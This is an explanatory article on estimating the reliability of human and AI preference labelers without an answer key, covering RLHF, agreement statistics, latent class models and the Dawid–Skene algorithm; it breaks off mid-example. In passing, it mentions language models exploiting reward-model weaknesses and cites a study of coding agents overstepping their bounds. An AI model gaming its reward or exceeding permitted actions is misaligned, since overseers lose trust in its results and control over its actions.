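# Estimating the reliability of human and AI preference labelers without ground truth

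## What is being measured when nobody holds the answer key?

A preference label is a judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models train their models on such labels and use more of them to compare the finished models. The labels come from people, from other language models and from reward models, which assign a numerical score to a response. Any of these sources can be wrong, and usually nobody has a list of correct answers to check them against. Researchers in medicine, crowdsourcing and psychometrics (the statistical study of tests) faced the same problem earlier and built statistical models that estimate each labeler's accuracy from the pattern of votes alone. How well these methods work for preference labels depends on what kinds of mistakes the labelers make and on what "better" means.

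### From a label to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbot answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The person preferred the second answer, and that choice is one preference label.

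Thousands of such labels can train a reward model. The usual method rests on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which ties the chance of a choice to the difference between two scores. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a two-point lead gives A an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The developer then trains a language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting far from the model's earlier behavior. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that without this penalty, the language model can exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Labeling mistakes in different directions partly cancel out over many comparisons, but when they lean the same way, the language model learns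 to produce what the labelers mistakenly favored.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although much of the feedback no longer comes from humans. An AI judge, a language model prompted to act as a labeler, is far cheaper and easier to scale than human labelers, as Coyne notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human and AI labels to train a family of open reward models of the same name. They gathered 40 million pairs of responses from public collections and kept 26 million for training. In the first stage, which covered roughly a million pairs, people labeled a "gold" set and AI judges labeled a "silver" set. The human labelers could consult search engines and AI assistants, and had to use a search engine to check facts, but made the final judgment themselves. The AI judges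 saw similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers then trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, searched for new pairs resembling those it got wrong, and passed these to the AI judges. The team ran this loop eight times.

The second stage involved no people and covered tens of millions of pairs that already had labels from their original datasets. If the reward model ranked a pair the same way as the existing label, by any margin, the team kept the existing label. If the two conflicted, AI judges decided. The team also used another reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, as a filter. A reward model's scores therefore helped select the labels used to train later reward models.

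In an experiment on the first round, filtering by AI judges without human examples raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The gain from human labels also depended on what information and tools people had. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points to a starting score of 71.0, compared with 3.2 points when people used the full protocol and its search tools. Because these scores measure the resulting reward models, they show which labels were more useful for training but not what share of the labels was correct.

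Labels of this kind are used well beyond the team that made them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers used a Skywork reward model for the last stage of training a language model. They took 75,815 prompts from a public dataset of human preferences, ignored the human labels, and used the reward model for every reward. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then scored the trained model on a benchmark of open-ended prompts, so neither step involved new human judgments. The win rate against an older model rose from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing.

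Other developers combine the sources differently:

- For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model on two sets of human preferences and a synthetic set about safety, and the training formula treats all of these labels as ground truth. The reward model then compared sixteen responses to each prompt, each with its neighbor in a circle.
- *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same data but compares every possible pair.
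- *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) draws on a training set that joins human preferences with preferences from GPT-4.
- *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes taking labels from ordinary users, some of whom read attentively while others may pick at random. A company can supervise the annotators it hires, but it has less control over its users.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

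A labeler is any source of preference labels, whether a person, an AI judge or a reward model. A panel is a set of labelers that judge the same comparisons. A labeler's accuracy is the share of comparisons on which its label matches the true answer.

That single figure can hide a lopsided habit, so medical statisticians split it in two. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, define sensitivity as the proportion of people with a disease whom a test correctly identifies, and specificity as the proportion of people without it whom the test correctly clears. To carry this over to preferences, one outcome has to count as "yes". Let "yes" mean that the longer response is better. Sensitivity is then the chance that a labeler votes for the longer response when it really is better, and specificity the chance that it votes for the shorter one when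 that is better. Prevalence is the share of comparisons in which the true answer is "yes". The three quantities determine accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{prevalence} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{prevalence}) \times \text{specificity}.$$

Suppose "yes" means that the longer response is better, and a labeler who favors longer responses has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 45%. Its accuracy is 70% on a set where the longer response is better half the time, and 90% on a set where the longer response is better nine times in ten, though its sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. Prevalence also depends on how the answers are coded. If "yes" instead means that the response shown first is better, a developer can fix prevalence at one half by presenting every pair in both orders, as NVIDIA did in training the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano*.

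Measuring any of this directly requires a benchmark, which medicine calls a reference standard. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues strictly define a gold standard as a reference standard with 100% sensitivity and specificity. The counterpart for preferences is a set of checked labels, meaning comparisons whose answers somebody has established independently of the panel. Skywork's "gold" labels are careful human judgments, which are not guaranteed to be error-free.

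Without checked labels, a statistician can treat the true answer as a latent class, an unobserved category inferred from the votes. The simplest latent class models assume conditional independence, meaning that among comparisons with the same true answer, one labeler's vote gives no information about another's. If two labelers are each right 70% of the time whichever response is better, conditional independence implies that both are right on 49% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree on 58%. If both are wrong on more than 9%, they have shared errors.

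### Why agreement is not accuracy

Developers without an answer key usually report agreement. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two labelers give the same answer. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for luck. With $P_o$ as the observed agreement and $P_e$ as the agreement to expect if each labeler voted at random, but with its usual frequency of each answer,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

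Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

Suppose labelers A and B judge 100 comparisons. Both choose the first response in 45 and the second in 45, and they split evenly over the remaining 10. They agree 90% of the time. Each chooses the first response in half of the comparisons, so $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. Two very different states of affairs fit these votes:

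| | Accurate pair | Inaccurate pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90 | 65 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 25 |
| Only A right | 5 | 5 |
| Only B right | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy of each labeler | 95% | 70% |

The inaccurate pair shares 25 errors, where conditional independence would predict 9. When the two labelers disagree, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy can be at most 95%. It could be as low as 5% if all 90 shared answers were wrong. More comparisons would not narrow this range. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Without further assumptions, the accuracy of two labelers is not identifiable from their votes.

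Published validations of AI judges rely heavily on these measures. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical literature, found a median kappa of 0.78 between AI judges and human experts across ten studies. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behavior in AI models, an AI judge matched human annotators on 86.7% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.71, conventionally labeled "substantial". The annotators matched one another on 88.9%, which supports the paper's conclusion that the judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. These figures don't show how often the judge or the annotators are right. By the arithmetic above, the annotators' average accuracy can be at most about 94% and could be much lower.

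Some pipelines also use agreement to choose their training data. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) has several AI models vote on which of two stories is better and keeps only the pairs with high agreement "to ensure annotation quality". Applied to the inaccurate pair in the table, such a filter would discard the 10 splits but keep all 25 shared errors, so the share of correct labels would rise only from 70% to 72%.

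Kappa can also look alarming when little is wrong. If two labelers search 100 items for a rare fault, agree that 96 are clean, and each flag two items that the other passes, they agree 96% of the time, but kappa is about −0.02. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their bounds, one AI judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for violations in reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare types of violation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) likewise found high raw agreement alongside kappa-type coefficients near or below zero. It also warns of the opposite error, because raw agreement makes labelers look more reliable than they are whenever one answer dominates.

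Agreement with people counts as accuracy only if we define their answers as correct. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that human evaluators were markedly inconsistent on complex tasks. The choice of answer key matters because AI judges tend to agree with one another more than with people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the correlation between five AI judges and three human raters was 88% of the correlation among the humans for task quality, but 58% and 66% on two more subjective scales.

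### Three meanings of "the right answer"

Subjective scales raise a harder problem than inconsistency, because it may be unclear what a correct label would be. In the South Africa example, both responses might name the correct president while only one advises checking a recent source. Neither would be factually better. A guideline that rewards warnings about outdated information would favor the longer response, but a particular user, or even most users, might still prefer the shorter one. "The right answer" can therefore mean a fact, the answer that a stated guideline implies, or what some person or population prefers.

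Coyne draws a related distinction between three reasons for a developer to listen to labelers. Under what Coyne calls extension, labelers apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them. Under evidence, labelers tell the designers about something that doesn't depend on them, either a fact or a community's views. Under authority, a representative group of labelers decides what the system should do, and its decision counts because of who its members are, not because they are thought to have found a correct answer.

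Developers have differed on what preference labels should measure. In 2022 the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic's researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them by agreement. A worker with unusual but considered views would have counted as inaccurate in OpenAI's project but as a useful source in Anthropic's. Coyne concludes that agreement measures suit labels about facts or the designers' wishes, where convergence suggests a common standard, but not labels that should reflect the variety of views in a population. For labels of that kind, the quantity to estimate is a proportion, such as 60% of people preferring the shorter response.

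Written standards have since become more prominent. Anthropic (2026) states that its later training stages aim for behavior that matches the values in a document called Claude's constitution. In one of its tests, a Claude model grades another's answers to 1,350 pairs of opposed political requests, checking whether both sides receive similar depth and quality. Grades in such a test are accurate if they apply the stated criteria correctly, whatever the grader or the public may prefer.

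Confusing the meanings can lead to choosing a worse AI judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The usual procedure takes one answer from each human rater, merges these into a single "gold" label, and selects the AI judge that matches it best. The judge selected this way performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for several defensible answers to the same item. The experiment used ratings of single comments, but the framework also covers pairwise comparisons.

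A latent class model that assumes one true answer per comparison suits tasks where labelers judge factual accuracy or adherence to guidelines. If labelers report their own tastes instead, the model can still estimate a "true" answer, but it may count a sincere minority preference as an error.

### The missing key in other fields

In medicine, the true answer often exists but is hard or impossible to obtain. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues give several reasons: the definitive test may be expensive or invasive, the patient may refuse it, the doctor may have medical grounds for withholding it, or the condition may have no generally accepted standard. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) starts with errors in patient records and shows how to estimate each observer's error rate even when the patient's true response is unavailable.

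Crowdsourcing projects buy labels from many strangers because expert labels are scarce. This leaves them few correct answers to check the workers against, and a majority of novices can outvote the one person who knows. In educational testing, the examiner normally writes the answer key. Psychometricians had no key when they studied what people know about their own culture, because a researcher from outside could write the questions without knowing the correct answers.

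Preference labeling adds further difficulties. AI judges may have learned from much the same data and could make the same mistakes on the same comparisons. Can a statistical model detect those shared errors from the votes? People may also disagree because they hold different values, with nobody mistaken. Can a model distinguish differences in values from mistakes? Finally, a reward model may appear reliable because developers compare it with labels that it, its teacher model or a related model produced. Can a model of the votes detect this circularity, or does it treat the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy?

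## How can agreement alone reveal how accurate each labeler is?

Agreement rates can reveal how accurate each labeler is if there are at least three labelers and they make their mistakes independently. Two labelers are not enough. With three, two accurate labelers agree with each other more often than either agrees with a careless one, so comparing the three pairwise agreement rates shows who is careless.

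### Three labelers, three agreement rates

Suppose a developer shows each pair of responses in random order and records a vote for the first response as +1 and a vote for the second as −1. Suppose also that no labeler favors a response because of its position (position bias). Labeler 1 then has the same accuracy, $a_1$, whether the better response is shown first or second.

Multiply the votes of labelers 1 and 2 on one comparison. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the product depends only on who was right. Now give labeler 1 a score of +1 for a right vote and −1 for a wrong one. Its average score is $a_1 - (1 - a_1) = 2a_1 - 1$. Under conditional independence the average of a product equals the product of the averages, so the average product of the two labelers' votes is

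$$m_{12} = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1).$$

The developer can calculate the left side without an answer key, because it is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) calls $2a - 1$ a labeler's reliability. It is 1 for a perfect labeler, 0 for one who guesses at random and negative for one who is usually wrong.

Three labelers form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown accuracies. Multiplying the two equations that involve labeler 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other labelers' reliabilities:

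$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{m_{12}\, m_{13}}{m_{23}}.$$

Suppose the votes show these agreement rates:

| Pair | Agreement | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Labelers 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| Labelers 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

For labeler 1, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 is 0.64. The square root gives a reliability of 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives labeler 2 a reliability of 0.6 and an accuracy of 80%, and labeler 3 a reliability of 0.4 and an accuracy of 70%.

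Small errors in the agreement rates can change these estimates a lot. If the rates were 76%, 66% and 60%, labeler 1's estimated accuracy would be 96%, and if they were 72%, 66% and 64%, it would be 85%. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the 90% estimate is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point if the developer had the answer key. Bonald and Combes prove that no other method can do much better. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error and roughly the inverse fourth power of the labelers' reliabilities, so halving everyone's reliability multiplies that number by about sixteen.

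The formula needs only the agreement rates that many papers already publish. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests a chatbot system for emotional support, reports how often three AI judges agreed on pairwise preferences, excluding ties. GPT-4o mini agreed with DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 82% of comparisons and with GLM-4.5 Air on 86%, while DeepSeek and GLM agreed on 91%. Under the formula, these rates imply accuracies of 87% for GPT-4o mini, 93% for DeepSeek and 98% for GLM.

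The last figure is hard to believe for judgments of emotional support. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier study in which people agreed with one another on about 81% of untied comparisons. The formula attributes all agreement to accuracy, so a bias the judges shared would also raise their estimated accuracy. The three agreement rates also cover slightly different comparisons, because each excludes those that either judge in the pair called a tie.

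### When accuracy depends on which answer is right

Length bias can make the simple formula's estimate wrong even without position bias. For example, three labelers might all favor longer responses as much as the one described earlier, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 45%. Each is 70% accurate when the longer response is better half the time. If their votes are conditionally independent, any two of them agree on 90.5% of comparisons where the longer response is better and 50.5% of the others, or 70.5% overall. The simple formula would then estimate their accuracy at 82% instead of 70%.

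The developer can avoid this by recording votes as "longer" or "shorter" and estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out the solution for three medical tests. Three kinds of measurement from the votes go into it:

- $p_k$ is the share of comparisons in which labeler $k$ votes "yes".
- $c_{jk}$ is the covariance of two labelers' votes: the share in which both vote "yes", minus the share $p_j p_k$ expected if their votes were unrelated.
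- $t$ is the average of $(y_1 - p_1)(y_2 - p_2)(y_3 - p_3)$, where $y_k$ is 1 for a "yes" vote and 0 for a "no".

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $s_k$ the sensitivity and $f_k$ the false-positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. Let $d_k = s_k - f_k$ be the gap between how often labeler $k$ votes "yes" when that is right and when it is wrong. Since $p_k = \pi s_k + (1-\pi) f_k$, the labeler's rate of "yes" votes lies $(1-\pi)d_k$ above its average when "yes" is right and $\pi d_k$ below it when "no" is right. Under conditional independence, votes vary together only because of these swings, so

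$$c_{jk} = \pi(1-\pi)^2 d_j d_k + (1-\pi)\pi^2 d_j d_k = \pi(1-\pi)\, d_j d_k.$$

The same cancellation as before isolates one labeler:

$$C_1 = \frac{c_{12}\, c_{13}}{c_{23}} = \pi(1-\pi)\, d_1^2.$$

If $d_1$ is positive, its sensitivity and false-positive rate follow:

$$s_1 = p_1 + \sqrt{C_1}\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}, \qquad f_1 = p_1 - \sqrt{C_1}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}}.$$

Prevalence comes from the three-way measurement. By the same reasoning, $t = \pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi)\, d_1 d_2 d_3$. If all three gaps are positive, dividing by the square root of the three covariances removes them:

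$$V = \frac{t}{\sqrt{c_{12}\, c_{13}\, c_{23}}} = \frac{1-2\pi}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}, \qquad \pi = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{V}{\sqrt{4+V^2}}\right).$$

The main text of the working paper has two misprints. It divides the covariances in $C$ by the rates of "yes" votes, and its prevalence formula has a plus sign that should be a minus.

Both accuracy estimates start from $p_1$. A labeler who ignored the responses would vote "yes" equally often whether or not "yes" was right, so its sensitivity and false-positive rate would both equal $p_1$. The term $\sqrt{C_1}$ moves these two rates apart. It grows when labeler 1's votes correlate more strongly with the others' votes, and dividing by $c_{23}$ adjusts for how informative the others are. For a given prevalence and rate of "yes" votes, a higher sensitivity estimate always comes with a higher specificity estimate.

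Pepe and Janes wrote that they had no intuitive explanation for why prevalence depends only on $V$, but the derivation suggests one. Suppose "yes" is rarely the right answer. In the few comparisons where it is right, all three labelers vote "yes" far more often than usual, and these large joint shifts make $t$ positive. When "no" is the rare answer, the large joint shifts are toward "no" and $t$ is negative. When prevalence is one half, the shifts in both directions are equally large, so $V$ is zero.

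In the length example, each labeler votes for the longer response in 75% of comparisons, each covariance is 0.04, and $V$ is zero. The estimated prevalence is therefore one half, and $\sqrt{C}$ is 0.2. The formulas give a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 55%, which are the true values.

The formulas above can also be checked against real data. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, analyzed chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, which three radiologists had each examined for thickening of the lining of the lungs. A computer search for the best-fitting values estimated a prevalence of 5.4% and, for the first radiologist, a false-positive rate of 1.1% and a sensitivity of 76.5%. The formulas give the same figures when worked by hand from the counts of the eight vote patterns.

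Walter and Irwig also tried treating the majority's opinion as the correct answer. The first radiologist then appeared to miss 14.5% of true cases, compared with 23.5% in the latent class model. Each radiologist's vote helps form the majority, so this method hides some of that radiologist's mistakes.

### Counting data points and unknowns

This method needs at least three labelers when all the comparisons come from one population and no accuracy is known in advance. With $n$ labelers, each comparison produces one of $2^n$ patterns of votes. The shares of the patterns must add up to 100%, which leaves $2^n - 1$ degrees of freedom. There are $2n + 1$ unknowns: each labeler's sensitivity and specificity, and one prevalence.

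| Labelers | Data points | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

When the order is random and neither labeler has position bias, two labelers' votes give only one useful number, the agreement rate, which is not enough to determine their two accuracies. Agreement of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 98% and 75%, or 100% and 74%. In each case the two reliabilities (twice the accuracy minus one) multiply to 0.48.

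Dehghani, Norouzi and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with wound infections in *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*. They tested 93 specimens with PCR, which detects microbial DNA, and culture, which grows microbes in a laboratory. Both tests were positive in 58 specimens and negative in 25. Only PCR was positive in 9, and only culture was positive in 1.

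If culture is perfect, these counts mean that PCR has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 74%. If PCR is perfect, culture has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 96%. Both explanations reproduce the four counts exactly, and so do many in between. When Dehghani and colleagues fitted a latent class model to the two tests, the estimates depended on the search's starting values.

They therefore added a third test, the Gram stain, in which a technician looks for bacteria under a microscope. The estimated specificity was 91% for PCR, 100% for culture and only 33% for the Gram stain. Adding a poor third test was enough to produce estimates, but they were imprecise, with a 95% interval for PCR's specificity that ran from 68% to 100%.

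Another option is to assume some of the unknown values. Hartnack, Nathues and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, had PCR and culture results for a bacterial disease of pigs. They set the specificity of culture at 100% on expert advice and let prevalence vary among 103 herds. They estimated PCR's sensitivity at 73%. When they dropped the assumption about culture, the estimate rose to 83% and its interval widened. For preferences, the equivalent would be to assume that one labeler never makes a certain kind of mistake.

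Having as many data points as unknowns does not guarantee a solution. If labeler 3 votes by flipping a coin, its covariance with each of the others is zero, and the formula for labeler 1 becomes zero divided by zero. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) gives the general condition, based on a theorem Kruskal proved in 1977. The labelers must be divisible into three groups, each with at least one labeler whose votes depend on the true answer.

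At least three labelers are also needed when they may choose "tie" as a third answer. According to Walter and Irwig, two labelers then provide 8 data points to estimate 14 unknowns, while three provide 26 to estimate 20. A developer could therefore keep the ties that the *MindTailor* agreement rates leave out, but would need more comparisons for stable estimates.

With exactly three labelers and two possible answers, estimating the seven unknowns uses all seven data points, leaving none to test conditional independence. That assumption must be justified by other knowledge. Pepe and Janes's published paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that the justification must rest partly on a clear definition of the disease and on the biology behind the test results. For larger panels, which provide more data points than unknowns, developers usually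 fit the model with an iterative method such as the one Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

### Two labelers and two sets of prompts

A developer with only two labelers can add a second population instead of a third labeler. Hui and Walter proposed this design in 1980 for medical tests. Two tests give three data points in each population, six in all. If the tests are equally accurate in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

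For preferences, let "yes" mean that model M's response is better than model N's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this kind of coding, with a win for one named model as the positive result. Prevalence is then M's true win rate, and the two populations can be two sets of prompts on which M wins at different rates. Suppose two AI judges, A and B, vote as follows:

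| Share of comparisons | Coding prompts | Creative writing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A votes for M | 78% | 54% |
| Judge B votes for M | 72% | 56% |
| Both vote for M | 60% | 36% |

Lee and colleagues show that the win rate a judge reports is a straight-line function of the true one:

$$\text{reported rate} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}).$$

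The slope is the gap $d$ from the three-labeler formulas. Between the coding and writing prompts, A's reported rate changes by 24 points and B's by 16, so A's gap is 1.5 times B's. If M's true win rates on the two sets differ by $\delta$, A's gap is $0.24/\delta$ and B's is $0.16/\delta$.

The covariances supply what is missing. They are 0.60 − 0.78 × 0.72 = 0.0384 for coding and 0.36 − 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.0576 for writing. Each must equal $w(1-w)\,d_A d_B$, where $w$ is the true win rate on that set. Substituting the gaps gives

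$$w_{\text{coding}}(1 - w_{\text{coding}}) = \delta^2, \qquad w_{\text{writing}}(1 - w_{\text{writing}}) = 1.5\,\delta^2.$$

With $\delta = w_{\text{coding}} - w_{\text{writing}}$, we have three equations in three unknowns. If the judges are better than chance, the solution is a win rate of 80% on coding and 40% on writing. Judge A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and judge B has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%.

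If M won equally often on both sets, $\delta$ would be zero and the second set would add no information. A $\delta$ close to zero is also a problem, because the calculation divides by it and so magnifies any errors. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, warn that the design can perform very poorly when the prevalences are similar.

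The requirement that each labeler be equally accurate on both sets is more doubtful. Suppose A is worse at judging creative writing than the example assumed, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, while everything else stays the same. A would then vote for M on 56% of the writing prompts. The method would estimate M's win rates as 72% and 28%, when the true ones are 80% and 40%. It would also lower B's estimated specificity from 60% to 55%, although B had not changed. Because six unknowns can match six data points exactly, these wrong estimates would fit the votes perfectly, and the fit would not reveal the error.

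*Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a tuberculosis test for vaccinated cattle, notes that wrongly assuming equal accuracy in two groups makes the estimates too high for one group and too low for the other. An estimate can even be too high for both groups. In the example with the weaker judge, A's estimated sensitivity is 92%, higher than its true value on either set of prompts.

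Veterinary researchers test the assumption by fitting the model to parts of the data. In *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, de Bronsvoort, Bagninbom and colleagues (2019) had results from two blood tests on 1,473 cattle in 13 administrative areas. They repeated the analysis for each of two regions and each of three age groups. They estimated one test's sensitivity at 91% in young cattle, 94% in adults and 86% in old cattle, and judged its performance consistent. However, the intervals were wide, and the one for old cattle ran from 66% to 99%, which leaves room for a considerable difference.

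A developer could do the same with many sets of prompts, refitting the model separately to coding, writing and factual questions. Each set would need at least two subsets with different win rates. Comparing kappa across the sets would not be a substitute, because, as Walter and Irwig point out, kappa changes with prevalence even when error rates stay constant. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 AI judges on three benchmarks and found that the gap between raw agreement and kappa varied with the mix of labels in each benchmark.

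Preference labelers may be more accurate on some prompt sets than on others. If M wins far more often on coding than on writing, its coding answers may be better by a wide margin, which would make those comparisons easier to judge. Using prompt sets with very different win rates makes the arithmetic more stable, but it may also make equal accuracy less likely.

### The mirror solution

Each of these methods has a second solution that fits the votes equally well. In the three-labeler example, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%, because changing the sign of all three reliabilities leaves the product of any two unchanged. In the two-judge example, the second solution has M winning 20% of coding comparisons and 60% of writing comparisons, with both judges worse than chance. Collecting more votes cannot show which solution is correct, because both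 predict the same frequency for every pattern of votes.

Statisticians exclude the mirror solution with an assumption, which can be quite weak. Bonald and Combes require only that the labelers' reliabilities add up to more than zero, so some labelers may be worse than chance. Egami and Shin suggest choosing one labeler as an anchor and assuming that it votes "yes" more often when "yes" is right than when it is wrong. Any other labeler is then better than chance if its votes have a positive covariance with the anchor's, and worse than chance if the covariance is negative.

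The anchor's condition is equivalent to sensitivity and specificity adding up to more than 100%. This is much weaker than requiring a labeler to be right most of the time about both answers. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a small language model checking answers accepted about 88% of the correct ones and 79% of the incorrect ones. It was usually wrong about incorrect answers, but it still met the condition because its sensitivity and specificity added up to about 109%. The labelers in the length example also meet it, with a sum of 140%.

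The assumption that a panel is right more often than wrong seems safe for ordinary comparisons, where the opposite would be unusual. It is less safe for prompts chosen because they mislead. If most of the panel prefers false but fluent responses to true but clumsy ones, the usual solution will rate the panel as accurate and mark the false responses as better. A clerical error that swaps the two responses in the records would have the same effect, because it would reverse every labeler's votes.

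A divided panel can make the choice hard even when the assumption holds. Bonald and Combes consider a panel in which two labelers are reliable, two are equally unreliable in the opposite direction, and the rest are only slightly better than chance. A few comparisons are enough to identify the two opposed pairs, but only the remaining labelers' slight accuracy above chance indicates which pair is right. As the panel's total reliability approaches zero, the number of comparisons needed to identify the right pair grows with the inverse square of that total. Checking a few labels from one clearly informative labeler would settle the direction for the whole panel.

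## How does the Dawid-Skene algorithm estimate labelers and answers together?

The Dawid–Skene algorithm starts with a guess at the correct answers, usually the majority vote. It estimates each labeler's error rates by counting how often their labels disagree with that guess, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each answer is given those error rates. It uses these probabilities to re-estimate the error rates and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Unlike the formulas for three labelers, it works for larger panels, for more than two possible answers and for labelers who skip some comparisons.

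### From patient records to crowdsourced labels

Dawid and Skene wanted to combine the histories that several doctors had taken from the same patients into a consensus. They fitted their model with expectation–maximization (EM), a general method for models with unobserved variables. They called EM "slow but sure".

The method spread with crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where projects usually collect several labels for each item and must combine them. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) used the Dawid–Skene model to decide which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence. Up to 25 crowd workers labeled each sentence, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach with trained annotators. The model also gave a probability for each final label, which agreement measures do not provide.

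### The model and its two steps

The model describes each labeler with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the labeler gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. For the labeler in the earlier examples who favors longer responses, the matrix is:

| | Votes "longer" | Votes "shorter" |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 95% | 5% |
| Shorter response is better | 55% | 45% |

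Each row adds up to 100%, so with two answers the matrix holds the same information as sensitivity and specificity. If labelers may also vote "tie", the matrix has three rows and three columns.

Let $\pi_k$ be the share of comparisons whose correct answer is $k$, and let $\theta^{(j)}_{kc}$ be the chance that labeler $j$ votes $c$ when the correct answer is $k$. If $y_{ij}$ is labeler $j$'s vote on comparison $i$, the probability of all the recorded votes, known as the likelihood, is

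$$L = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}.$$

The inner product includes only the labelers who judged comparison $i$, so missing votes are left out. Multiplying their probabilities is valid only if their votes are independent given the correct answer. The sum runs over the possible answers because the correct one is unknown.

EM searches for the values of $\pi$ and $\theta$ that make $L$ as large as possible. Its expectation step applies Bayes' rule to each comparison. The posterior, meaning the probability of answer $k$ given the votes, is

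$$q_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} \pi_{l} \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{l,\,y_{ij}}}.$$

The maximization step then re-estimates each labeler by counting votes, with the posteriors as fractional counts:

$$\theta^{(j)}_{kc} = \frac{\text{sum of } q_{ik} \text{ over comparisons where } j \text{ voted } c}{\text{sum of } q_{ik} \text{ over all comparisons } j \text{ judged}}.$$

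The new $\pi_k$ is the average of $q_{ik}$ over all comparisons.

### One round on five comparisons

Suppose Ana, Ben and an AI judge each vote on whether the longer or the shorter response is better in five comparisons. For each comparison, the algorithm starts by using the share of votes for "longer" as the probability that the longer response is better.

| Comparison | Ana | Ben | AI judge | Starting probability | After one round |
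|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | longer | longer | longer | 100% | 96% |
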